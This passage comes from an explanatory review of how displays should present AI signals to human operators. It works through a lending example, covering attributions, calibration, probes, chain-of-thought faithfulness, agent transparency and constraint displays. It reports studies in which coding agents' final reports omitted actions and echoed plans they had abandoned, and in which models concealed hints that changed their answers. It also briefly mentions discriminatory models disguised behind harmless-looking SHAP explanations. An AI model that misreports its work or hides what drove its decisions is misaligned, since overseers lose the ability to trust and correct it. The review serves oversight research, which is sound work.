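To leave an input out, the method has to replace it, usually with values from the reference group, so the choice of group affects the answer. If the bank compared this applicant with people who had held their jobs for ten years, the eight months might count against the applicant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a case in which two reference points gave opposite signs for most features, even though the model and input were the same. That case used a different attribution method, but SHAP also depends on a reference.

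None of these numbers shows whether the bank should make the loan. For that, the officer needs the break-even point. Suppose the bank charges 12% on a one-year loan and loses 60% of the amount lent if the borrower defaults. Ignoring the bank's own costs, the expected profit on each dollar is

(1 − p) × 0.12 − p × 0.60

This is zero when p = 0.12 / 0.72, or 16.7%. At the reference risk of 10%, a $10,000 loan would earn the bank $480 on average. At 25%, it would lose $600, so the debt ratio and the late payments have raised this loan's risk above the 16.7% limit.

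The officer can use the same calculation to compare options. A guarantor who reduces the loss on default from 60% to 20% raises the break-even point to 0.12 / 0.32, or 37.5%. The loan would then earn $400 on average, even with the same score. Without a guarantor, the bank would have to charge 20% interest to break even, and more if the higher instalments made default more likely. A smaller loan would reduce the expected loss in dollars but leave the break-even point at 16.7%, so it would be profitable only if it also lowered the risk of default below that level.

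The calculation also shows when uncertainty matters. If the model's error band runs from 15% to 35%, the loan might earn $120 or lose $1,320. A display that only marked it "over the limit" would overstate what the bank knows, and the officer has a reason to check the applicant's income before deciding. With the guarantor, the whole band is below 37.5%, so the officer doesn't need a more precise score to make a profitable loan.

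### Counterfactuals, anomalies and agents

A counterfactual is a change in the inputs that would reverse the model's output, such as a lower debt ratio that brings the loan under the limit. It is easier to act on than an attribution because it names a change. Analysts still have to check that the applicant or the bank can make the change, and that it would affect repayment as well as the score. For example, an applicant who moved a debt into a relative's name would lower the recorded ratio but have no more money to repay the loan.

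An anomaly score is harder to link to a limit because it shows how unusual a case is, not how likely it is to be fraud. The bank has to learn from past cases how often unusual ones turn out to be fraud. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) addresses a similar problem for security analysts, who decide whether to escalate an alert or close it. It outlines a comparison of three screens: one without confidence values, one with raw confidence, and one that adds uncertainty and a recommendation based on the cost of mistakes. If a missed attack costs $50,000 and an investigation costs $500, for example, any alert with more than a 1% chance of being real is worth investigating, even though nearly all alerts close to that threshold will be false.

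Proposed actions are perhaps the easiest signals to link. If an agent proposes new terms for a group of loans, the bank can calculate what the portfolio would look like afterwards and compare the result with its ceilings, without any explanation from the agent.

An agent's own account of its work is less reliable for this purpose. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with their action logs in a collection of 5,851 sessions. A report referred to about one action in eleven, and the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan. Any summary omits most actions, but a developer who reads only the report cannot tell whether it omits something important. About 0.3% of the actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting whole folders, and a display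 could list these directly from the log. The study does not establish how often the reports were false, because its AI judge accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human coder had rejected.

Some agents also produce value estimates, which predict the total reward that will follow from an action. Their meaning depends on what the reward counts. Suppose a debt-collection agent is rewarded for money recovered within 90 days. It might accurately estimate a higher value for repeated phone calls than for a payment holiday. But the reward doesn't include the bank's duty to treat borrowers fairly, so the estimate can't show whether the calls would breach that duty. The display would need a separate check for that constraint and would have to label the estimate "expected recovery in 90 days", not "best action".

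### Readings of a model's internal state

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to detect how a chatbot represented its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The readings were correct for 94% to 98% of test conversations. But AI models wrote these conversations while playing users with assigned characteristics, and real users may be harder to classify.

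A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. To test whether the chatbot used the information, Chen and colleagues altered its internal representation and looked for changes in its answers. In one example, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set its representation of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that no direct flights were available. A similar effect in a bank's chatbot could hide a cheaper loan from some customers, so the socioeconomic status reading is directly relevant to the constraint of equal treatment.

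Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations down into a small number of active patterns, or features, drawn from a much larger set. Another AI usually writes a description of each feature. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts used such descriptions to predict whether features would be active on given passages. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. The features came from the 60 that scored best for interpretability, so the result doesn't show how good the descriptions usually are. It also doesn't show whether the features influenced any decision.

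Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested that kind of link more directly. In one of their cases, a language model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. They gave AI predictors a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Neither sparse-autoencoder features nor two other tools that describe activations in words improved the predictions. The tools usually picked up both the topic of the edit and the behaviour, but almost never the causal relation between them. One tool's output included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

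The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, where an AI auditor had to find a behaviour that researchers had trained a model to hide. They may therefore help find problems even if they don't help explain an individual decision. For a loan officer, an active feature labelled "irregular income" would show that the model represents irregular income, which the officer could also find in the file.

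These signals have reached different groups of people. Loan officers and control-room staff already work with default scores and proposed actions. Members of the public have seen feature attributions and counterfactuals in online studies, and *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested explanations of a drone intrusion detector on operators in simulated attacks. There is little evidence about how operators use value estimates. The 19 people who saw Chen and colleagues' probe readings were mostly students or researchers trying out a chatbot rather than supervising one at work. Sparse-autoencoder features remain largely a research tool. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, piloted an interface for them with five doctoral students who already knew the method. Until there is better evidence, it makes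 sense to show these features only to auditors, and to show operators a probe reading only when tests have linked it to a change in the model's behaviour.

### Restated signals keep their errors

The main danger of this approach is that restating a signal in terms of a goal can make it look better founded than it is. "Expected loss on this loan: $600" looks like an accounting figure, but it depends on the model's risk estimate of 25%. If the true risk is 12%, the loan would earn an expected $336, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

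Feustel, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding*, found some evidence that this can mislead people. They made a credit model systematically wrong by reversing all the labels in its training data. Their 80 participants could ask a dialogue system about the model's decisions, and in some dialogues the system also offered general knowledge about lending. Average agreement with the wrong model was 4.15 out of 5 in dialogues where participants accepted this offer and 3.30 in the others. This knowledge explained why savings or a bank account matter to lenders in general, so it could seem as reasonable beside a wrong decision as beside a right one.

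The result is suggestive at best. The higher-agreement group had only 13 dialogues, and since participants chose whether to ask for the extra information, those who asked may have differed from the rest. The effect also did not appear in a second scenario, about diabetes. In Dikmen's investing experiment, by contrast, people with access to domain knowledge relied less on the AI when it was wrong. The results may differ because knowledge helps people when they can use it to check a particular output, but misleads them when it only makes the output sound reasonable.

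**Correlated inputs.** Salary and bonus tend to rise together, and a model can predict default about equally well by relying mostly on either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when equally good models rank two inputs in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable when the bank retrains the model, and complete. The paper also reports a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, using 25 models that differed only in their random seeds. For 43.2% of the rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which model the bank used. This matters in the United States, where lenders have to tell rejected applicants the reasons.

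The problem does not affect every bank. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in 32,581 real Lending Club loans, because one input in each correlated pair clearly mattered more than the other. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes a different symptom, in which SHAP gives one of two correlated inputs a positive value and the other a negative one. An officer might then think that a high salary helps the applicant but a high bonus hurts them.

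The work model can help by grouping correlated inputs. Salary, bonus and overtime all belong under repayment from income, and their combined contribution should be more stable than their ranking within the group. Grouping works less well when correlated inputs belong to different parts of the hierarchy. For example, years in employment may rise with income but also reflect job stability, and the AI model's output does not show which of these mattered.

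**Poor probability calibration.** A model's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 25 of every 100 applicants with a score of 25% default. This is a property of the model, whereas trust calibration concerns the operator. When a display compares scores with a limit, calibration matters most near that limit. If applicants who score 15% default 20% of the time, the display would show their loans as profitable, but a $10,000 loan would lose $240 on average. A model with this fault can still be well calibrated overall if it overestimates the risk of other applicants.

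The bank may also struggle to find the fault. If it declines everyone above 16.7%, it has few recent outcomes to check the scores just above that limit against. Older records from when the rules were looser could help. The bank could also deliberately make a few loans above the limit, though it would lose money on some of them.

**Attribution mistaken for cause.** Sarpong and Commey found published papers that treat an attribution as the change in output that would follow from changing an input. The lending example shows why this is wrong. The break-even point of 16.7% is about −1.6 in log-odds. The applicant's score is 0.5 above it, and the late payments contributed exactly 0.5. If the bank replaced the applicant's payment record with typical values from the reference group, the score would fall to −1.9, or about 13%, well below the break-even point. The score would fall by more than 0.5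 because the late payments also increase the effect of the debt ratio in this model.

Even this recalculation describes only the model, so it doesn't show that a better payment record would make this applicant more likely to repay. Late payments might be a sign of unstable income, in which case paying off the arrears would improve the score without reducing the risk. To learn what would reduce the risk, the bank needs evidence about borrowers, such as results from a trial of different repayment dates.

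Attribution methods can also disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey report a comparison of six methods in which the typical rank correlation was below 0.5. They also describe a way to train a model that discriminates against real applicants but produces harmless-looking SHAP explanations. This is a concern for a bank that buys its model from a supplier.

### Written reasoning

A language model can explain a loan decision in terms of goals and limits, such as affordability and the bank's policy, and still leave out what changed the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. Researchers usually can't observe this directly, so they change one factor and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions that factor. An example in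 *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds the word "secretly" to a story about someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report. If the model's judgement of that person changes, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

In 2025, Anthropic used this kind of test on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It inserted hints into questions, such as a suggested answer, and looked for cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. An operator who sees only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

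These percentages depend heavily on which model does the scoring. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a Redwood Research project, found that Claude Opus 4.8 rated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as much more faithful than the older Claude 3 Opus did on the same transcripts. The differences between the tested models are still informative. Of the thirty models tested, the newest GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed incorrect hints most often, yet they rarely mentioned them. All thirty were less likely to acknowledge a hint when it was correct. For many of the newest models, the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning, so a hint missing from the summary may still have been mentioned in the reasoning.

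Hints in exam questions differ from lending decisions. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested a somewhat closer case by asking models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to make deployment decisions. The models' explanations omitted some factors that substantially changed these decisions.

Larger models may explain themselves more faithfully, but a bank can't assume that they will. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited a text to try to reverse their own prediction, and the share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Young, however, found that model family and training method predicted faithfulness better than size did. For now, operators should treat written reasoning as a list of points to check against the file.

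### Checks before a signal appears on a display

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which covers the reference group, the treatment of missing inputs and known failures. Most of these items belong in the documentation for whoever maintains the model. For an operator's display, the bank can run a shorter set of checks, and each signal should pass every check that applies to it.

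1. Write down the event, the period and the group of people that the signal refers to, and confirm that the constraint uses the same ones.
2. Compare past scores with actual outcomes in a narrow range around the limit, and do this separately for each main type of loan.
3. Retrain the model at least five times with different random seeds or samples of the data, and count how often the main reasons for a decision change.
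4. Replace the model's learned weights with random ones and recalculate the attributions. If they barely change, they do not describe what the model has learned.
5. Change an input that the explanation presents as important and run the model again. Then change inputs that the explanation leaves out, because written reasoning often fails by omission.
6. For a probe or a sparse-autoencoder feature, alter the internal pattern and see whether the model's decisions change.
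7. Feed the display with a deliberately wrong model, as Feustel and colleagues did, and ask experienced staff to pick out the wrong cases. If they can't, the restatement is making outputs more persuasive without making errors easier to catch.

The bank should repeat these checks whenever the supplier replaces the model, since a new version can behave differently even if the screen looks the same. The display can still show some signals that fail the checks in a weaker form. If the ranking of salary and bonus is unstable, it can show their combined contribution, and if the scores are unreliable near the limit, it can show a range. Written reasoning that leaves out decisive factors has no obvious weaker form, and the officer may be better off with just the default score and the break-even point.

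## Choosing between showing constraints, the AI's reasoning and several options

A signal that has passed its checks still has to share the screen and the operator's time with other information. Designers can use that space and time to show the limits of the work domain, the AI's reasoning, or a comparison of several options.

Suppose an agent proposes to lend $10,000 over five years to an applicant who asked for three years. A constraint display would show the new instalments against the applicant's income, and the expected loss against the bank's limit on losses. An agent-transparency display would show that the agent lengthened the loan to make the instalments smaller, and what the agent expects to happen next. A display of several options would compare the advantages and drawbacks of the five-year loan, the three-year loan, a smaller loan and a loan with a guarantor, without recommending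 one.

### The case for showing constraints

A constraint display works whatever the source of the advice. The loan officer can use it to judge a scoring model's output, a colleague's suggestion or their own idea, without relying on the AI's explanation of its reasoning. It can also help with events that nobody planned for. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues argued this for nuclear control rooms in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*. They noted that the industry had not yet widely adopted the approach, partly because few representative studies had measured its practical benefits.

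A constraint display gives little help in choosing among the many plans that can satisfy every limit. It may also show a problem too late. If an agent is going to change the terms of 200 loans overnight, a display of the current portfolio looks normal until the changes have gone through, so the loan officer also needs to know what the agent plans to do.

### The case for showing the AI's reasoning

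Most work on agent transparency builds on the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The model applies these steps to the agent. Level 1 covers its current actions and plans, level 2 covers its reasoning, and level 3 covers the outcomes it projects and their uncertainty. In one experiment, the agent was a robot travelling with a squad of soldiers. Its display showed its current resources, then its priorities in following the squad, then the effect on its future resources and how uncertain that effect was.

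An operator who sees all three levels can, in principle, catch a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. Chen, Barnes and colleagues later wrote that performance in their simulation experiments consistently improved as agents became more transparent. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed largely the same evidence and called it "fickle". Performance did not always improve from level to level, and the effects on situation awareness were weak or absent. Different teams had also put different information at the same level, so their experiments did not really test the same model. Chen and Barnes's summary therefore looks too strong, although the evidence leans towards their conclusion.

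A broader review leans the same way. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found 17 experiments, about half of them military, with between 10 and 176 participants each. The results depended on the operator's job:

- In six experiments, participants responded to an agent's proposals. Three found that transparency helped people both accept correct proposals and reject wrong ones, and none found an increase in workload. Response times went in both directions.
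- In five, participants supervised automation and could step in. Most of the results favoured transparency, with the exception of a nuclear study described below.
- In six, participants only monitored. The effects were unclear, partly because few of these studies measured performance.

One worrying result from the first group was that airline pilots checked a flight planner's proposed diversions less often when the planner was more transparent. They may have accepted the planner's reasons when they should have tested them. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people without expertise in the job, usually students or members of the local community.

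More recent experiments have used a simple task in which people choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, with advice from an automated aid. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants accepted correct advice more often with high transparency than with medium transparency. They also decided faster and reported less workload, which the researchers attribute to using icons and graphics where other studies had used text. But participants rejected wrong advice no more often, so transparency reduced underreliance but not overreliance. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, transparency did make participants better at telling right advice from wrong. Information about the aid's confidence did not have this benefit, which suggests that a confidence value is not an adequate replacement for the aid's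 reasons.

Operators can learn some of this information in training instead of seeing it on the screen. Before a simulated ship-collision task, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (*Transparent systems, opaque results*, 2025) told participants which attributes an imperfect aid used to make its recommendations. These participants followed the aid more and performed better. A list of what the model ignores might be equally useful to a loan officer.

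The most realistic evidence comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant. The first two concerned automation of individual components, such as controllers and protective functions. The transparent version showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, and added detailed displays and spoken messages. With it, crews responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where the messages explained what equipment had failed and why.

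In the third experiment, an agent took over the procedures and started the whole plant from cold. Two extra displays showed its current step, any alerts, and its past and coming actions. Crews with these displays reported no less workload and no better situation awareness, and did no better at reaching their goals. They also detected fewer process deviations and made fewer checks than crews who had to infer what was happening from the plant's own measurements. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators couldn't watch the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. The experiment changed both the kind of automation and the placement of the information, so we can't tell which change removed the benefit.

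### The case for showing several options

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller argues that explaining a recommendation comes too late to help much. He instead proposes evaluative AI, in which the system may narrow down the options, but the operator picks which one to examine and asks for the evidence for and against it. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions reduces seven possible diagnoses to three. A doctor who selects one of them sees that the lesion's location and colour support it, while its asymmetric shape counts against it.

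Part of the argument rests on a study of trainee anaesthetists, in which the best decisions came from those who formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixed on their first diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. A recommendation with reasons gives people an early view but usually only the evidence for it.

One way to calculate the evidence is a quantity called weight of evidence:

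weight of evidence = ln [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

Here h is the hypothesis, e is a piece of evidence, and the two P terms are the probabilities of seeing e if h is true and if h is false. Suppose 30% of borrowers who default had late payments in the year before the loan, compared with 10% of those who repay. Late payments then have a weight of ln 3, or about 1.1, in favour of default. If 20% of defaulters and 40% of repayers have lived at one address for ten years, that evidence has a weight of about −0.7. The officer sees both weights and judges what they mean for this applicant.

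*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested this method in two experiments. Participants made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong outputs than those who received recommendations with explanations, but they also relied slightly less on correct ones. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) showed evidence only when participants asked for it. They made little use of it, and their decisions did not improve significantly. Miller had foreseen this risk and also expected the approach to take more mental effort than a recommendation.

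*Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, provides further evidence against withholding recommendations. The study used the uncrewed-vehicle task and separately varied whether participants received a recommendation and how much other information they saw. Recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate. Extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, even though people without one seemed to study the information more closely. The study didn't test evaluative AI, because the information wasn't organised as evidence for and against each option, but it does suggest that removing the recommendation isn't enough to make people reason well.

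**GridOptions.** The best-known working example is the GridOptions tool at TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid. Leyli-abadi and colleagues classify it as evaluative AI. As Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe in *GridOptions Tool*, it covers part of the 110 kV grid with nine controllable substations. Operators can relieve an overloaded line by opening or closing switches inside these substations, which sends the power along different routes. The evening before, the tool builds its plans for the next day in four steps:

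1. It calculates the load on every line, for every hour and every permitted arrangement of switches, including the load after any single component fails. Grid engineers call this the N-1 test.
2. It keeps arrangements that stay within the limits for many hours in a row.
3. It joins these into plans for the whole day, and repeats the search with different weights on line loading, number of changes and complexity.
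4. It groups similar plans, picks the best few of each group, and checks them in the simulator that operators already use.

This leaves 20 to 30 plans. A table shows each plan hour by hour, with the highest line loading, the number of substations to change and the number of open switches. Yellow and red mark loadings above warning thresholds. Simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%.

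Thirty new plans a day proved too many for operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they use it on a real grid. They also had to wait for the calculations. In its first deployment, TenneT therefore used a fixed shortlist, which it could update about once a month after reviewing new plans with the operators. The tool still calculates how each listed plan would perform the next day. Operators get less of the variety that several options are supposed to provide, but they already understand the plans on the list.

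GridOptions also falls short of Miller's idea because operators can't yet enter their own plan and compare it with the others, an improvement Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest. The tool doesn't show how uncertain its results are either. Viebahn and colleagues evaluated the plans but not the operators' decisions, so the tool's effect on reliance is unknown.

A list of options can also omit a good one without anybody noticing. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, worked on the same kind of problem at TenneT. They looked for every plan that no other plan beats, meaning no alternative is at least as good on all criteria and better on at least one. For example, a plan with 96% loading and four changes and a plan with 99% loading and one change would both stay on the list, but a plan with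 99% loading and three changes would not. Their method treats consecutive hours with the same arrangement as one block, which leaves few enough combinations to check them all. For a heavily congested day, this took under three minutes once the line loadings had been calculated. It found plans with few changes and no overloads that an evolutionary search, which improves plans by trial and selection, had missed.

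They did not compare their method with GridOptions. But GridOptions samples its weights at random, so it may also miss good plans. Even the complete list is complete only for the chosen criteria and the permitted switches. It also depends on the forecasts being correct and on a simplified calculation that does not check voltages.

### How much detail, and when

All three approaches can produce more information than an operator has time to read. Researchers in aviation have used construal level theory to decide what to show first. According to this psychological theory, people think about distant events in terms of general features and goals, and near ones in terms of concrete details. Earlier work on military systems used the theory to define six levels of information, from a headline that takes about ten seconds to read to a full record that takes over an hour.

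Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, adapted these levels for an assistant that suggests the order of landings and take-offs at Alicante airport in Spain. They kept four:

| What the controller sees | When | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of expected traffic | Before and during the shift | Under 5 seconds |
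| Suggested change of order and its main reason | During the shift | Under 10 seconds |
| Data behind the change | During the shift, on request | Under 1 minute |
| Log of all changes | After the shift | 1 to 5 minutes |

In busy periods, controllers may want only the suggestion and a short reason. They can click for the data when traffic is lighter. The theory doesn't fully explain this design, because it associates near events with concrete detail, whereas a controller with an aircraft about to land gets the shortest summary. Reading times seem to explain most of it. The levels also differ from those of the abstraction hierarchy, which run from purposes to physical objects. A single broken switch can be the most urgent thing on a screen, and a question about the purpose of a loan scheme may take an hour to answer.

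A short reason can leave out the information a controller needs to check it. The assistant explains an aircraft's place in the sequence mainly by when it should use the runway. That time depends partly on a machine-learning estimate of when the aircraft will land, so if the estimate is wrong, the explanation repeats the error. The controller has to open the next level of explanation to find the data, and is least likely to do so when busy.

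Venditti and colleagues had tested only simple prototypes with controllers when they published. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, provides some evidence on whether people benefit from choosing the level of detail themselves. In the first experiment, 73 students each completed 150 uncrewed-vehicle missions. Participants used the aid more accurately when it was more transparent, but letting them choose the amount of transparency worked no better than a fixed setting. Showing details on request may still save space, but anything an operator needs to catch a serious error should be visible from the start.

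### Which failures each approach exposes

The approaches differ most when something is wrong with the advice, or when the advice is good but looks wrong.

| Problem | Constraint display | Agent transparency | Several options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad input data | Exposed if the display has an independent measurement | Exposed if the display shows the data and their age | Usually missed, because every option uses the same data |
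| Wrong objective | Exposed if the plan breaks a limit | Exposed if the agent's stated goal is its real one | Exposed if the neglected goal is one of the criteria |
| Sound plan that the operator would not have chosen | Shown to be acceptable, but not why it is better | Explained | Easy to compare with the operator's own plan, if that is on the list |

Bad data caused the most serious failure discussed in this literature. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The sensor was faulty in two fatal accidents. The pilots had no indication that the software was active, and their manual did not mention it. Skraaning and colleagues argue that showing the pilots what the automation was doing could have helped them greatly. A constraint display might also have helped, but only if it used other instruments, since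 one fed by the faulty sensor would have shown the same false reading. Skraaning and colleagues don't conclude that all automation should be visible. Stability control in cars, for example, works silently and saves thousands of lives a year.

A wrong objective is harder to see. The debt-collection agent that is rewarded only for money recovered within 90 days could accurately explain why it prefers repeated phone calls without mentioning the bank's duty to treat borrowers fairly. A constraint display would show the breach if the duty sets a definite limit on calls. If the duty is only a general priority, a comparison of options may work better, because the officer can see that a payment holiday recovers slightly less money but puts much less pressure on the borrower. The comparison shows this only if someone has included pressure on the borrower as a criterion. In his own comparison of five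 kinds of decision support, including evaluative AI, Miller finds that none helps determine what the people affected value. The upper levels of an abstraction hierarchy are one source of such criteria.

Operators may rely too little on the AI when its plan is sound but unfamiliar. The five-year loan may look careless to an officer who always offers three-year loans. A constraint display would show that the loan is affordable and within the ceiling, but the officer could still reasonably prefer the usual offer. The agent's reason, or a direct comparison of the instalments and total interest on both loans, gives the officer a basis for changing their mind.

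### A rule for choosing

One interface can combine these approaches. GridOptions presents several plans in a table that also shows how close each one comes to the grid's limits. A sensible starting point is to always show the limits that the decision could break, and to decide whether to add the AI's reasoning or several options based on the time available, the operators' expertise and the failures that matter most.

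An operator with only seconds to decide should see one proposal, its effect on the limits and a one-line reason. With several minutes or more, the operator can compare a few options. If the agent acts on its own, its next actions should appear beside the equipment or accounts they will change, not on a separate screen.

Experienced staff can usually think of a plan themselves, so the interface should let them enter it and compare it with the AI's. Newcomers need to see fewer options and more of the AI's reasoning. Both groups should see unfamiliar kinds of plan in training before they have to use them.

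What the display should show depends on the type of failure expected. If bad data are the main danger, it should show the source and age of the data and at least one independent measurement. If the objective may be wrong, it should show what the AI optimises and which goals it ignores. If operators tend to reject good plans, it should compare the AI's plan directly with theirs.

The evidence supports some of these recommendations much better than others. Giving people a proposal with reasons has the most support, though mainly from studies of students doing simplified tasks. The advice to keep information about an agent close to the process fits the nuclear results, but those experiments did not isolate the effect of placement. Support for comparing options is mixed, and the advice on expertise is close to guesswork because few studies have compared experts with novices. The advice on matching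 displays to types of failure rests on argument, since none of these experiments gave the same operators all three kinds of display and then tested them when the AI had bad data, when it had a wrong objective and when it had a sound but surprising plan.

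## Drawing constraints so that operators can see them

Designers need to draw a limit so that operators can read it at a glance when they are busy and reason from it when something happens that nobody planned for. To meet both needs, ecological interface design uses Rasmussen's account of how people control complicated systems, which sorts behaviour into skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based levels.

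### Skills, rules and knowledge

Skill-based behaviour is practised movement that needs little conscious attention, such as keeping a car in its lane. Rule-based behaviour is responding to a familiar cue with a known action, as when a loan officer notices that a payslip is missing and asks for it. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of how the system works. People use it when no rule fits, for instance when a loan officer has to work out how a factory closure will affect fifty borrowers.

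One instrument can serve all three levels. An operator might nudge a valve to hold a temperature needle on its mark, shut down a heater because the needle has entered the red zone, or use the reading to work out where the energy in a tank is going. Rasmussen called the needle a signal when it guides movement, a sign when it triggers a rule and a symbol when the operator reasons from it. The level depends on the display, the operator's experience and the difficulty of the task, so a novice may have to reason about something that an expert recognises.

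Vicente and Rasmussen argue that displays should let operators rely on perception where possible, because it is faster and takes less effort than reasoning. They cite an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which people judged sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. Arithmetic gave more exactly right answers but also some extreme errors, and its answers had more than ten times the spread of those judged by eye. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that perception suits control rooms because staff see the same screens for years and can learn to read them very well, though they don't claim it is always better.

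A display that shows the wrong structure can also mislead people, even experts. In an experiment by Erik Hollnagel, control engineers often treated an industrial process as if its parts fitted together the way the screen showed them, though they had the training to know better.

Vicente and Rasmussen conclude from this that a display should never force people to think harder than the task requires, but should still support all three levels of behaviour. They turn this aim into three design principles.

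1. **For skills, let operators act directly on the display.** Small visual elements should combine into larger ones in the same way that small movements combine into larger ones. Skilled musicians read a group of notes as one shape and play it as one movement.
2. **For rules, give each constraint its own cue, and keep the match consistent.** The water level at Three Mile Island failed this test because it stopped tracking the amount of coolant. If a cue always corresponds to the underlying constraint, an operator who merely follows cues will often act as well as someone who reasons from first principles.
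3. **For knowledge, show the work domain as an abstraction hierarchy.** Operators can then trace the consequences of an action on the screen and don't have to hold the whole network of causes in their heads.

The first principle has practical limits. In *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) point out that a pilot in turbulence needs solid controls, not a touchscreen. Vicente had recommended that operators act on the display whenever possible, but van Paassen and colleagues recommend it whenever appropriate.

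### From equations to shapes

The second principle requires a match between constraints and cues but doesn't specify what the cues should look like. One answer is semantic mapping, in which the geometry of the display follows the equations of the domain. For example, a designer could draw the flow into a reservoir as a horizontal bar, the flow out as a second bar below it on the same scale, and a line joining their right-hand ends. The line is vertical when the flows are equal and leans to the right when more water enters than leaves, so the operator can see that the reservoir is filling without subtracting one flow from the other.

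The tilt of the line is an emergent feature, a property that appears only when the parts are combined. In a configural display like this one, the parts form a shape that shows the overall state, and the operator can still read each part, such as the inflow, on its own.

A shape that combines data also needs to mean something in the domain. A polar graphic plots each value on its own spoke and joins the values into an outline. The outline is easy to see, but reordering the spokes changes it even when nothing in the domain has changed. Holt, Bennett and Flach (2015), in *Emergent Features and Perceptual Objects*, compared four displays by how fast and accurately people identified the state of a system. People did best with a configural display on coordinate axes, followed by a bar graph, plain numbers and then the polar graphic.

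Matching a display's emergent feature to the goal of the task doesn't guarantee a good display, so designers have to test the drawing itself. In *The Complex Role of Perceptual Organization in Visual Display Design Theory*, Sanderson, Haskell and Flach (1992) expected people to detect failures best with a display that had this match. In their first experiment, it made no difference. In the second, they explained the match to participants and told them how to use it, but a different display still gave the fastest detection. They suspect that other features of the drawings were more noticeable.

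The psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed the proximity compatibility principle in 1987. It holds that a display should place information close together when people need to combine it, and set a value apart when they need it alone. Closeness can come from position, a shared colour or a connecting line. *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display* (1989), which Wickens co-wrote, studied how space and colour affected people's analysis of aircraft stall conditions.

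A book chapter, *Semantic Mapping versus Proximity Compatibility*, treats the two ideas as alternatives. Proximity compatibility starts from the operator's mental operation, while semantic mapping starts from the laws of the domain. A designer can still use both by grouping the quantities that operators have to combine and then choosing a shape that follows the equation relating them.

### The solution space diagram

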